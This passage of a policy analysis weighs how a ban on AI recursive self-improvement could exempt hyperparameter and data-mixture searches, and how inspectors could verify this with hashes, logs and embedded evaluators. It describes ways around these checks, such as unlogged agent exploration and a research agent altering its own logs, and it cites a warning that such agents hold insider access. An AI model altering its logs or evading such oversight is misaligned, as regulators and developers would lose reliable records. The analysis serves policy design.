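| No code written by AI | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| A person approves what the developer adopts | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets, if someone checks the values | Meets, if someone approves the final changes |
| Computation cap | Meets (about 4 × 10^19) | Meets (about 3 × 10^18) | Fails (about 8 × 10^20) | Depends on the trials | Meets (at most 2 × 10^20) |
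| Result stays out of frontier models | Meets | Meets | Meets | Depends on the target | Meets |

The conditions on listing and on code sort these cases best, and each handles some cases that the other doesn't. A single test could combine them by requiring that people write every setting and option before the search begins, and that only the chosen values pass from the search to the new model. The second requirement excludes any code, filters, prompts or training text that a language model writes during the search. A language model could still suggest the values.

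This wording would protect neural architecture search if people had listed the building blocks. It would not protect the trained classifiers that developers use to remove poor web pages, because a classifier's choice of documents is more than a list of values. A broad ban would need a separate provision for these classifiers. A language model could still redraft the list every night, though the developer would leave a series of dated lists.

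### Does the result improve the searcher?

Conditions on technique don't cover whether the new model goes on to design another. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on the security risks of new technology, announced a research project on that side of the problem in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The project is a partnership with the Future of Life Institute and has an $875,000 grant. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the project's director, Jackson, addresses how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

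The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* can serve as a test with three parts:

- An AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code.
- The improvement makes it meaningfully more capable.
- The improved version makes further improvements, so that the gains compound.

DoReMi, RegMix, µTransfer and Karpathy's agent all fail the test, because none of the models they improve takes part in the next search. A language model that picks its successor's learning rate from a fixed list could pass parts of the test if the successor did the same job for the next model. Excluding that case would depend on the word "meaningfully", which requires a judgment about size.

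So the three-part test and the conditions on technique can give opposite answers about the same search. A model that tunes its own successor by searching a fixed list meets the test's first part, while an open-ended agent that improves a toy model does not. A drafter who worries about compounding could deny the exemption when the new model's predecessor runs the search, even if people wrote the list. The company would lose little, since it could use an ordinary optimizer instead.

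The Institute expects recursive self-improvement to unfold gradually, through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents, and reports no consensus on what signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. AI companies also disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply the term to any feedback from AI on improving models, which could include a proxy, and others only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. In the same article, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

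An exemption could use a scale instead of a single dividing line. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, that sorts AI systems into five levels of self-improvement. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of self-improvement. A law could exempt the lowest levels, but someone would still have to assign each project a level, and a project can move up a level when an engineer edits a prompt.

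### What an inspector could see

Software can check one feature of the proposed exemption. In a hyperparameter search, the training program stays identical across trials and only the settings change. For each trial, a developer could compute a hash of the program, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. Under RegMix, all 512 trials would have the same hash but different sets of shares. Under autoresearch, the hash would change with almost every experiment.

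The developer could also send a regulator the hash of its search-space list before the first trial, without revealing the list. An inspector who later asked for the list could hash it and confirm that nobody had changed it since. The experiment logs that many teams already keep would supply the remaining records, such as the time, settings and score of each trial.

These checks work only on trials the developer logs. A team could explore with an agent on unlogged computers, then run a logged search that includes the agent's best recipe as one option. A program's behavior can also change while its code stays the same if it reads instructions from a data file, so the hashes would have to cover every file the program reads. And a hash shows when a list existed but not who wrote it.

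Whoever keeps the logs also has to protect them. RAND researchers Sarma, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to sensitive code, data and models. An agent that could write to its own log could alter it, deliberately or by mistake, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot access it.

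Disclosure requires less of a developer. The draft bill by Whitesides covers an estimate of work done without human review and metrics that the developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business", which gives a company that expects awkward questions some reason not to keep those metrics. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier companies of how much research they automate, how much computation goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements come from AI-generated ideas. The last would matter most for the exemption but is the hardest to measure, since an engineer may read an agent's suggestion and later rewrite it by hand.

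California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office, every three months by default, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to LawAI's explainer for technical staff, the law does not specify what the summary must contain or require companies to hand over the assessment itself.

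LawAI suggests that employees press for more disclosure, including the rough share of experimental, training and inference computation used for AI-assisted or AI-directed research, and whether agents work under logging and human approval. A company that promises such details in its published safety framework must keep the promise until it changes the framework. But the share of computation would not indicate whether a search was open-ended, as the comparison between µTransfer and Karpathy's agent shows.

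Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could look at the code and ask the engineers what the agents do, so they are best placed to notice when agents running a "mixture search" begin to write filters. But the work is slow. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating one rate of progress. Hyperdimensional reports that some AI researchers were sceptical of the findings, partly because of the redactions.

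A law could improve on this by requiring that the full findings go to an agency in confidence and a shorter version to the public. LawAI notes that SB 53 already protects the confidentiality of what companies submit. Evaluators could cover a handful of frontier companies this way but not thousands of universities and small firms, which is a reason to pair inspection with an exemption for anyone who does not build frontier models.

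A list of approved methods would spare inspectors most of this. For RegMix, they would only need to check that a company had used the method as published, with its fixed sources and random draws. But the list would soon be out of date, because researchers have published at least eight related methods since RegMix, including CLIMB, FastMix, DeMix and RegMix-D. An entry might also cover too much, because a method's name does not specify what its users put in the search space.

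### Rules that do not sort techniques

Lawmakers could drop the exemption if the ban limited the scale of training, regardless of the kind of search a developer used. An inspector would need to know only how many operations a run took, and the student and the firm with the invoices would be far below any likely limit. But Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their own threshold to become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so they add restrictions on research, which again requires deciding which experiments count.

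Under a waiting period like Amodei's, an inspector would also not have to judge techniques. The inspector would check which model handled each request from the research teams, not what the request was for. A company could weaken the rule by training a small model to imitate the new one, unless the law treated the copy as the same model. It could also ask the new model for a long research plan during permitted safety work and give the plan to an older model.

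In June 2026 Jeremy Howard proposed a different restriction, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no company could use a lead to pull further ahead. He was responding to Anthropic, which he accused of using its best model for frontier research while planning to sabotage others who tried. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Willison quotes it, says that Anthropic had introduced new measures because recent models could speed up their own development. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement himself and would rather open it up to everyone, but he argued that a company that calls for a slowdown should accept this limit.

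The frontier would still advance under his rule. Suppose laboratory A's model scores 60 on some index and laboratory B's scores 55. B may use A's model in its research, and if B reaches 62, the frontier has moved. B must then stop using its new model, while A may use it and try to reach 64. The two could pass each other indefinitely. The leading laboratory could also keep improving its next model with human researchers, older models and proxy searches. The rule would probably narrow the gap between laboratories more reliably than it would slow the field.

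It would also require someone to rank the models, including unreleased ones. A laboratory could keep its best model internal and let a rival rank first in public, or choose a benchmark that placed it second. Giving everyone else access to the top model would also spread any dangerous abilities it has, such as skill at breaking into computers, unless the laboratory could withhold those and share the rest.

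On the question of an exemption, though, Howard's rule shares the main advantage of the waiting period. It restricts one named model at a time, so a developer can run any search with any other tool. Neither rule would forbid ordinary machine learning or stop an open-ended agent that used an older model.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to wait for evidence of danger. If automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, and they want any policy to avoid disadvantaging more cautious laboratories. Howard's rule might disadvantage them, since it applies to whichever laboratory leads, however careful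 it is. Fist, Khan and colleagues' approach would not affect hyperparameter search until a threshold was passed. One of the first cases to decide after that would be a data-mixture search run by a company's strongest model.
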